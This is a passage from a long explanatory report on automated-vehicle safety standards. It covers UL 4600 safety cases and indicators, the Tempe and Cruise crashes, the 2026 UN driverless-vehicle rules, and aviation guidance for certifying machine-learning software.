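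According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the 2019 voting draft required at least two figures for claims about perception: the rate of false negatives (objects the system misses) and the rate of false positives (objects it reports that aren't there). Suppose a developer tests its software on single images of 10,000 pedestrians, and the software misses 100. The developer argues that a 1% miss rate is acceptable because the car takes many images a second and will almost certainly recognise the person in the next one.

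UL 4600 also covers the effects of biased or incomplete test data. An engineer prompted to look for them sorts the results by clothing and finds that 80 of the 10,000 people wore yellow high-visibility jackets, and that the software missed all 80. The miss rate for everyone else is only 0.2%, but the developer's argument fails because the software will also miss a road worker in yellow in the next image. These figures are invented, but the problem is real. Prince recalled that Koopman used to describe a system that scored more than 90% on its test data but missed everybody in yellow, the colour that Pennsylvania's road workers wear.

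After retraining the software and releasing the car, the developer needs to know whether the claim holds in service. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

For example, the safety case might claim that the car recognises at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians before they are within its stopping distance. Suppose the fleet passes 50,000 pedestrians in a week and recognises 200 of them too late. That is four in every 1,000, and the claim allows only one, so the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. While the engineers look for the cause, the company can slow the cars down, keep them out of certain streets or take them off the road.

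Late recognition is a leading indicator because it gives warning before an accident. A count of pedestrians hit would be a lagging indicator, and UL does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators partly solve the problem of test mileage, as do counts of false braking.

But a car that never recognises road workers in yellow won't record that it recognised them late. The developer would need another way to count the workers it missed, perhaps by having people check a sample of the recordings. Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator can disprove a claim but can't prove it, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give every one an indicator. They suggest monitoring the indicators by looking for accidents that no indicator lower in the argument had predicted. This would expose a problem like the failure to recognise workers in yellow, but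 only after somebody was hurt.

### Lessons from elsewhere

Koopman and his fellow drafters intended both the safety case and the standard to change with experience. If a developer's indicators show that a claim in the safety case is false, the developer corrects the car and the safety case. Because other companies could make the same mistake, anyone can propose at any time that UL add a prompt about it to the standard. Revisions of this kind added the material on trucking and crashes.

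For the first edition, the drafters had to take most of their lessons from other fields. Prince explained that the pitfalls include mistakes from earlier software of any kind. An earlier standard for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream, also helps manufacturers build a safety case without overlooking known hazards. The definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard.

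A list like this partly substitutes for a failure record. It gives developers hazards to look for but not how often they occur, and it can't include hazards unique to driverless cars that nobody has thought of yet. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to the lists.

New lessons also depend on whether companies are willing to share them. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by the standard's principal contributor, a developer doesn't have to show the technical content of its safety case to anyone outside the company. A company can therefore discover a serious problem and fix its own cars without telling anyone. Marten could collect records of a thousand boiler explosions because explosions were hard to hide, but a failed indicator isn't.

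### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, at night, with one operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software made of her in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

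| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
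| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have avoided her by starting to brake just over two seconds before impact. It had first detected her more than three seconds before that point.

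The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which ISO's drafters also tried to limit with their mileage target. The car then slowed only gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

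Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had no safety division, rarely reviewed its in-car camera recordings, and had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier.

UL 4600 would have been relevant to several of these problems, because it covers object tracking, pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, and the company's safety culture. A developer trying to show that its car tracks people reliably would have had good reason to count how often the car changes its classification of an object. That count would also have been a useful leading indicator, because it could have revealed the flaw on ordinary drives. The developer also could not have justified the one-second delay in a driverless car by saying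 that the operator would take over.

However, the operator is mostly outside the standard's scope. UL 4600 doesn't cover how effective human supervisors are, or road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a supervisor. Uber could have written a good safety case for its future driverless car and still had this crash while testing a prototype.

### San Francisco, October 2023

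Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already running cars without anyone behind the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

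*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman was the main drafter of UL 4600, so he is not a neutral judge of what a developer should have foreseen, but the facts come from Cruise's own investigators. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. It stopped tracking her shortly after the Nissan hit her and recognised her only intermittently after that. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her.

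After the impact, the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car's side, so the car began to pull over, which would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. The woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout. The car stopped because it detected that a wheel was slipping, and otherwise might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of failure ISO 21448 deals with.

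Seven months earlier, UL had expanded its prompts on the aftermath of a crash. The third edition added examples of crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions and hazards from vehicle functions that start up after a crash. A developer that took these seriously would probably have asked where everyone was before allowing the car to move. A simple solution would have been to wait for a remote operator to confirm that it was safe. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) names this as one way Cruise could have avoided the dragging. A remote operator connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

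A prompt doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The same dismissal could have appeared in a safety case as an argument that the event was too rare to matter, and an assessor who was mainly checking for completeness might have accepted it. To challenge it, the assessor would have had to question the estimate of how rare the event was, with no record of similar accidents to compare it with.

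The standard would not have helped with how Cruise reported the crash either. More than a hundred employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators the next day. California's vehicle regulator says Cruise didn't mention it, and Cruise left it out of its first two written reports to the federal road safety agency. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, shut down Cruise's operations. UL 4600 leaves legal and policy questions to others, and a company's duty to tell regulators about an accident has to come from the law.

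### Was 2020 too early?

Some people objected that UL was writing a standard before the industry had settled on a technology, and that the standard would lock in methods that would soon be out of date. The unofficial guide answers that UL 4600 requires no particular technology, and that the panel expected to revise it every year or two. Companies can also keep using an older edition for a reasonable time after a revision.

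The first part of the answer has held up well. Nothing in the two crashes suggests the standard pushed developers towards a bad design, and its prompts apply to a car with or without laser sensors. The revisions have been less reliable. UL published three editions in three years, then none for more than three and a half years, a period in which the Cruise crash happened and driverless taxis spread to more cities. The reply to the "too early" objection depended on regular updates, though the standard may not have needed many changes.

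Waiting would also have been risky, because companies were already testing on public roads. The NTSB accepted in 2019 that safety standards for finished driverless cars would be difficult to write, but thought that rules for testing them were achievable. UL 4600 largely leaves out testing rules, which were the ones most relevant to the Tempe crash.

### The missing pass mark

The law firm BLG (2020) called UL 4600 a standard of care rather than a test. A developer can meet it with a car twice as dangerous as a competitor's if the developer has argued that the higher risk is acceptable. When UL published the standard, it warned that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle (The Robot Report).

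Koopman and Widen argue that no single figure for risk would be enough. They want a driverless car to be safer than human drivers in comparable conditions, but also to avoid negligent driving, follow industry standards and regulations, and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers kill eight people in cars and two pedestrians over some distance, while driverless cars kill one person in a car and four pedestrians over the same distance. A regulator that looked only at total deaths would approve the driverless cars because the total had halved, even though pedestrian deaths had doubled.

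This is a good argument for having several limits, but not for having none. A better defence is that elected governments and their regulators, not UL, have the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. UL expected them to use its standard alongside their own rules. Until they do, each company chooses its own acceptance criterion.

### An assessor on the payroll

The independent assessor can be an employee of the developer. Prince said the assessor should not belong to the engineering department and might come from a separate safety group. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, but the standard doesn't require it. The drafters' original 2019 plan included external assessment, partly so that lessons would reach the standard and partly for transparency.

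An employee assessing the system knows it well and can see confidential data, so an internal check is better than none. But they may also know how much money a delay would cost, which could bias their judgment. The risk of bias is greater with a safety case than with a product test, because the assessor has no measured limit to point to and must tell colleagues that their argument is incomplete. The results can also stay private. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when an assessor signs off, only "the people in the room" know about it.

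### Who uses it

This secrecy makes it hard to tell how many companies follow UL 4600. Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks for Walmart and other retailers, publicly calls it the foundation of its safety case. Aurora has published a safety case that contains the same elements, according to Prince, but doesn't say it follows the standard. Uber published its own framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 was finished. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for Edge Case Research, list nine automotive supporters, including Baidu and Nissan, three insurers and a freight company. Neither Waymo nor Cruise is on the list. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard", although Waymo also uses a safety case.

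The idea of a safety case has therefore spread more widely than formal conformance to UL 4600. UL reported in 2023 that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard. In the United States the standard remains voluntary, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* states that no mandatory federal rules apply specifically to autonomous vehicles. Uptake of an earlier voluntary measure was poor. By late 2019 only 16 developers had sent the federal road safety agency the safety self-assessment it had requested, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

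According to UL Standards & Engagement, the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial trucks that cross state lines. Manufacturers would have to produce a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. This requirement would add the acceptance criterion that UL 4600 lacks. UL presents UL 4600 as a way to build the safety case.

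## The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles of 2026

UL 4600 lets each company decide how safe its car must be and whether to tell anybody when a claim in its safety case turns out to be false. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted two texts that go further. In countries that apply them, manufacturers will be legally required to submit a safety case and report dangerous events. The texts' acceptance criterion requires the vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but they give no method for measuring how well such a driver drives.

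### Regulation 157: numbers for one narrow task

The forum started with a much narrower rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which it adopted in June 2020. It was the forum's first rule for a system that lets the driver stop watching the road. A car could use the system only at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice this meant motorway traffic jams. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the car normally had to wait at least ten seconds before bringing itself to a stop.

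Regulation 157 also defined which collisions the automated car had to avoid. When a slower car moved into its lane, it had to avoid a crash if the time left before contact was more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This applied only if the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The v/12 term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows the system time to react. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Testers can stage this on a track and check whether the cars collide.

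Such a formula was possible because few kinds of events occur in a motorway jam. Amendments in 2022 raised the speed limit to 130 kilometres an hour and permitted lane changes, but a city street would need many formulas, including some for events nobody has thought of. Regulation 157 already required an audit of the manufacturer's safety work in addition to tests. The European Union did much the same in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which required documentation and a safety management system as well as tests because the systems were so complex.

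### One draft for two treaties

The forum administers two treaties, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on a law firm's blog, compares them. The forum adopted a text under each:

| | UN Regulation | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Typical members | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
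| Vote needed in the forum | Qualified majority | Consensus |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country decides whether to put into its own law |

The voting rules come from the Council of the EU. Members of the 1958 Agreement mostly use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle before it can be sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, acts later if it finds a problem. If the texts under the two agreements had set different technical requirements, a manufacturer would have had to prove the same system safe twice. A text that required government approval before sale would also have had little chance of consensus under the 1998 Agreement.

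The drafting group, which had been working since 2019, therefore wrote one set of technical requirements and adapted the procedures around it. For example, a late correction to the Global Technical Regulation replaced "approval authority" with "assessment". Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. The forum also amended about 90 regulations so they would work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

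In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The official notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives a later date for the UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The Regulation will take effect when the six-month objection period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

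The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the forum's vote formally establishes it, and each member is then expected to start adopting all or part of it into national law. A member that decides it can't must explain why in writing. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

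### What a manufacturer has to show

Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, described the approach to the forum in March 2026. The drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that collects the forum's documents.)

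A safety management system is a company's procedures and responsibilities for keeping its vehicles safe, from design to the end of their use. Manufacturers must have one and submit it to audit. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the authority check that the company's safety policy covers its principles, its organisation, evidence of commitment, and ways of engaging staff in a safety culture. An audit of Uber before the Tempe crash would have found shortcomings, since the company had no safety division. But auditors can confirm that a policy exists more easily than they can confirm that staff follow it.

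The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible and explain their limits. If a simulated car stops in 30 metres on a wet road and the real one needs 34, a near miss in the simulation may be a collision on the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and their suppliers in the United States, objects that these requirements extend to the qualifications of staff who work on the simulator. It wants assessors to look at the simulator's results instead. That is reasonable for scenarios that a tester can repeat on a track, but when a scenario is too rare or too dangerous to stage, the assessor has little evidence except how the company built and checked the simulator.

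Track tests and drives on public roads complete the evidence. Each country may also run its own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, one of many listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor can choose scenarios from the system's description and the safety case, and test inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Another proposal is that manufacturers should not test only with engineers as users. But the rules don't specify how many scenarios are enough. For tests of what the system does when it can no longer drive normally, the Commission proposed that manufacturers justify the number they chose, and removed a reference to statistical methods for setting it. The Alliance complains that manufacturers face an "infinite test space".

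The safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument, as under UL 4600. The main difference is that the authority assesses the case, and under the UN Regulation the manufacturer can't sell the system as approved until the authority is satisfied. An independent reviewer must also look at the case. The Alliance points out that the draft doesn't specify whether this reviewer must come from outside the company.

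Some of the requirements concern driving behaviour. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic rules, and not cause collisions. After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it otherwise. If the Cruise car had followed this rule in October 2023, it would not have dragged the woman beneath it. The Alliance worries that in some places help may take a long time to arrive. A stationary car can block a road, but the risk to a person trapped under a moving one seems a good reason to accept that.

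The Alliance also considers the ban on causing collisions impossible to meet, because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The ban applies only to collisions that the system's driving causes. A guidance proposal from the engineering society SAE suggests how to apply the ban before approval. If the system is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show that it has dealt with the reasons. Collisions after approval would go through the reporting system.

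### Reporting as a legal duty

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report to the authorities. Manufacturers must give prompt notice of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. A duty to report gives a regulator grounds to punish false reports, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Cruise, for example, left out of its first written reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

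The thresholds are controversial. One is whether a person needed medical attention, which the Alliance says could include somebody who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. Another is whether the vehicle needed towing, which a driverless car may need after a minor bump breaks a sensor. The Alliance would prefer the thresholds NHTSA has used for its own crash reports since 2021. Makers of heavy vehicles told the drafting group that sudden deceleration, one of the triggers for their data recorders, is an unreliable sign of a crash.

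A low threshold produces many trivial reports, but a regulator needs to hear about minor events if it wants a warning before somebody dies. Sorting the reports seems worth the effort while the technology is new, and the forum could raise the thresholds later.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) advises NHTSA to fill a more important gap by having reports include the miles that each system has driven. A count of crashes alone, like the count of American boiler explosions in 1880, doesn't give a rate. The organisation also wants reports to record whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was involved.

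The reports can become a shared failure record only if somebody combines them. Otherwise, twenty countries could each receive one report of the same rare fault without any of them seeing a pattern. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and licensing in North America, asks for one international database of incidents. Even within the EU, no central agency yet monitors crashes involving assisted or automated driving, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky*, a statement from a European road safety group about a different set of rules.

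Each vehicle must carry a data storage system that records safety-related events, such as when the automated system was switched on. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data in a standard format, with the manufacturer's help in interpreting it. Without the recording, only the manufacturer would know which system was driving. APCIA (2026), a trade association of American insurers, wants similar access under US law. It asks for crash data, images and video to be available on reasonable terms, because crash investigators need to know which system was driving.

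### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The requirement to match a competent and careful driver is the closest thing in the rules to a pass mark. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales had earlier consulted the public on three possible standards for Britain: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

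The average driver is the easiest of the three to measure, because countries count crashes and estimate mileage. But as in Waymo's comparison, the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Showing that a fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers in general is easier than meeting the UN criterion. Even that comparison requires matching the types of roads and vehicles, which Koopman and Widen describe as a complex task in itself.

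For now, manufacturers define what counts as a competent and careful driver. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they have applied it, with allowance for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, base their approach on good driving behaviour, or combine the two. The guidance does not favour any of these options, but it recommends care in choosing and interpreting data on human drivers.

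Regulation 157, for example, came with a reference driver, a model of how a competent driver responds when another car starts to drift out of its lane. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when the drift becomes noticeable to avoid a crash. An automated car that has 24 metres at the same closing speed and still hits the other car has driven worse than the model.

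The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. A manufacturer who assumed a driver half a second slower would get a distance of 26 metres, and the same crash from 24 metres would then count as unavoidable. An authority therefore has to examine the reference driver as closely as the car. The model also covers only a few situations in which the right response is to brake. It does not describe how a careful person decides, after a collision, that somebody may be lying under the car. A behaviour-based approach, which lists what a good driver would do and checks whether the system does it, could include that decision, but only if somebody thinks to list it.

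Consumer groups and manufacturers make almost the same objection to the criterion but propose different responses. Consumer Reports calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria for judging it, and the Alliance thinks it is too early to put into law a standard that nobody can yet quantify. Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards, and cites its December 2024 survey, in which 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones and 3% wanted less strict ones. Until research provides better measures, the Alliance would rely on the other general requirement in the rules, that the system be free from unreasonable risk.

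But "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "competent and careful". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo assesses the residual risk of each new deployment against a set of criteria, but the company still has to judge how much risk is reasonable. The comparison with a human driver at least gives an authority a basis for argument. For example, the authority can look for evidence of whether a careful person would have seen a pedestrian.

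The official guidance may settle some of this, though it can't add new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the UN Regulation is expected to take effect.

### What approval authorities now need

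Under Regulation 157, an authority could check much of a vehicle's compliance by measuring distances and times. Under the new rules, it will also have to audit a company's management, decide whether a simulator's results are reliable, find the weak step in a long safety argument, choose revealing confirmatory tests, and notice patterns in reports from the road. The Alliance doubts that any country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the rules require. It adds that the draft sets no deadline for a decision, no procedure for appeals and no clear qualifications for auditors.

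The Alliance would benefit from light supervision, but its doubts about the authorities' capacity are hard to dismiss. Few people have built a driverless car, and most of them work for companies that an authority would have to assess. An assessor who can't follow the technical argument may check only that every section is present.

Mutual recognition makes this more serious. In reply to a question from Switzerland, Britain said that the draft's provision on the competencies of authorities applied only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that accept it. A country with no specialists can therefore rely on one that has them. But a manufacturer could apply wherever it expects the easiest assessment, and other countries that apply the regulation would normally have to accept the result. One aim of the guidance is to make authorities apply the rules in the same way, and the drafting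 group has put mutual recognition on its list of provisions to review.

No authority in the United States approves cars before sale, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would check the safety case. Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment the safety case would become a "documentation exercise". AAMVA asks for third-party review and published summaries. The Alliance replies that a safety case contains years of confidential engineering work, that lawyers could use it against the company in court, and that NHTSA has no legal power to approve a car before sale. It also argues that American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and that a duty to write an argument does not meet this requirement. It suggests putting that duty in a separate regulation on documents, under which NHTSA could audit them. This would answer the legal objection, but if NHTSA audited the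 documents only after the cars were on sale, the public would bear the risk of a bad argument until then.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than a validation of the technology, and said it expects experience on the road to be the true test. It also wants the law not to hold users responsible while the system is driving. The drafting group has asked for three more years to continue its work. The first version leaves out remote assistance, among other subjects. This is the help that people in a control room give to a car that can't determine how to proceed.

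## Machine learning in aircraft: European, American and industry guidance

Under the United Nations rules, authorities will have to judge how a car maker works as well as how its cars drive. Since the 1980s, aviation regulators have judged software mainly by how its developers work. Their main standard, DO-178, dates from 1982, when airliners had only begun to depend on computers and there was little record of how their software failed. The American aviation standards body RTCA publishes it, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12. The current version, DO-178C, appeared in 2011. A company may propose another way to show that its software is safe, but few do, because American and European regulators already accept DO-178C.

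### Objectives instead of a failure rate

An engineer first works out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The answer gives the software an assurance level, and the level fixes how many development objectives the company must meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | 30 |
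| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much less safety margin, heavy crew workload, perhaps injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly less safety margin or more work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check is done by someone who did not produce the work. Typical objectives are that every detailed requirement traces back to a broader one and that the tests exercise all the code.

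When engineers calculate whether a system meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, they enter failure rates for the pumps and circuits, but for the software they have only its level, which doesn't correspond to a failure rate. The 1992 version of the standard gives no way to estimate software failure probabilities, because none of the methods considered during drafting was judged reliable enough. Level A software is checked more than level C software, but nobody can say how much more reliable that makes it.

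DO-178 appears to have worked well. Airliners have flown with software developed under it for more than forty years, and there is no well-known case of investigators tracing a fatal airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements. Poor requirements, however, have contributed to accidents. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than a hundred people, because its flight-control software could not handle a particular pattern of false readings from one sensor unit. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

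Critics object that no data connect the objectives with reliability. Every company that wants level A meets all 71 objectives, so no one can tell from the safety record which of them prevent accidents or whether 40 would work as well. Backup systems and trained pilots also catch many software errors before anyone is hurt. Littlewood and Strigini raised the general problem in 2011, when they found little evidence on whether the profession's recommended practices work. The safety record is good evidence that the objectives as a whole work for conventional programs from experienced companies, but much weaker evidence that they would work for a program that nobody wrote line by line.

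### Why a neural network doesn't fit

Suppose a requirement is that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes a line of code that checks both conditions. A reviewer can trace that line to the requirement, and would be suspicious of any line that couldn't be traced to one.

Testers then measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. At level C they must run every statement, which takes one test here, with the aircraft low and its wheels up. At level B they must also test the decision's opposite outcome, which takes a second test. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests in total: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. Code that never runs in any test based on the requirements may do something that nobody asked for.

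A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this many times. A training program, rather than the developers, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs match a large set of examples. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain how this affects traceability and test coverage under DO-178C. No individual weight corresponds to a requirement, so the weights can't be traced to requirements. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, adds that full coverage of a network can't reveal a missing requirement or a shortage of training data.

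A neural network can dangerously behave in ways that nobody intended. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor stands on a pylon with a similar triangular shape. In a conventional program, a reviewer might have found and questioned a rule that triangles are helicopters, but the network had no such line of code to find.

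Randomness is not the main difficulty, because a perfectly repeatable network can still mistake the same cone for a helicopter on every flight. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the official description of the committee writing a new standard, calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic", but The Air Current, an aviation news service, points out that a network that has stopped learning can give the same output for the same input every time.

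### Seven years of drafting

The engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE each set up a committee on the problem in 2019. The two committees, G-34 and WG-114, work as one. EUROCAE wanted a first report within six months, but the joint committee did not publish it until April 2021, as SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). This statement of concerns compares the existing aviation standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems, and sets out what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that the traditional methods do not provide enough confidence by themselves.

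In December 2024, SAE International published *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques that SAE did not intend as guidance.

The standard (SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324) has taken longer. When the committee met in Brazil in December 2023, it was on draft 5B and still reconciling "conflicting views" (SAE Update, 2024). A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. Slides for a meeting with the American regulator that August give June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Neither body appears to have published it by early December.

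The committee had planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, at about the same time as the standard. EUROCAE now lists them, together with a volume of supporting information, for June 2027. The first companies to use the standard may therefore have to interpret it without the examples.

UL finished UL 4600 much faster, but the aviation committee wants regulators to accept its text as proof of compliance, so companies and regulators have more reason to argue over each clause.

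### The machine-learning constituent and the W

The draft adds a layer between the aircraft system and its individual pieces of software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE call this layer the machine-learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and assessors treat it as a single unit.

A system that finds the runway in a camera picture might use one routine to shrink the picture and adjust its contrast, a network to mark the corners of the runway, and another routine to convert the corners into a position. All three belong to the constituent. If the aircraft's software adjusted the contrast differently from the software that prepared the training pictures, the network would receive pictures unlike those it was trained on, and an assessor who looked only at the network's weights would miss the problem.

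Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. They divide the requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for smaller and smaller parts down the left side, then test the parts, the systems and finally the aircraft up the right side. The committee puts two Vs side by side, which makes a W.

In the first V, developers write requirements for the constituent and define the conditions in which it must work. They collect and label data, then divide it into separate sets for training, comparing models during development, and the final test. They then train the model and check it against the requirements.

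In the second V, engineers turn the trained model into software or circuits for the aircraft. They follow DO-178C for software or DO-254 for electronic hardware, without changes. They must also show that the model still performs as well as it did on the training computer. Its performance can change because an aircraft computer may store each weight less precisely to save memory. A network that gave an obstacle a score of 0.502 might then give it 0.498, and a system that reports only obstacles above 0.5 would miss it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't check this on an isolated piece of software, so they have to test the model after installing it in the larger system.

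Developers can use DO-178C to show that the aircraft's computer multiplies the weights correctly. The draft relies on learning assurance, a term from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to show that the weights themselves are good. Learning assurance is the planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will handle inputs it was not trained on. Most of this work concerns data. If the runway finder has to work on rainy nights, the developer must show that the data include enough rainy nights, that the runways are labelled correctly, and that none of the final test pictures are in the training set. An auditor must also be able to trace the installed model back to the exact data and training run that produced it.

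The committee took some ideas from outside aviation, including from UL 4600, but kept the basic design of DO-178C, in which the objectives and evidence depend on how much harm a failure could do.

### Level C and below

The first edition will cover only models trained offline by supervised learning, which means learning from examples labelled with the right answers. The model must not change in service. The committee also excludes anything above assurance level C. A company must first analyse the hazards of its function as usual, and it can't use the standard if a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

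SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as protection against the uncertainty of a new technology. EASA has set the same limits for its first approvals. It also doesn't allow a network a lower assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger conventional system.

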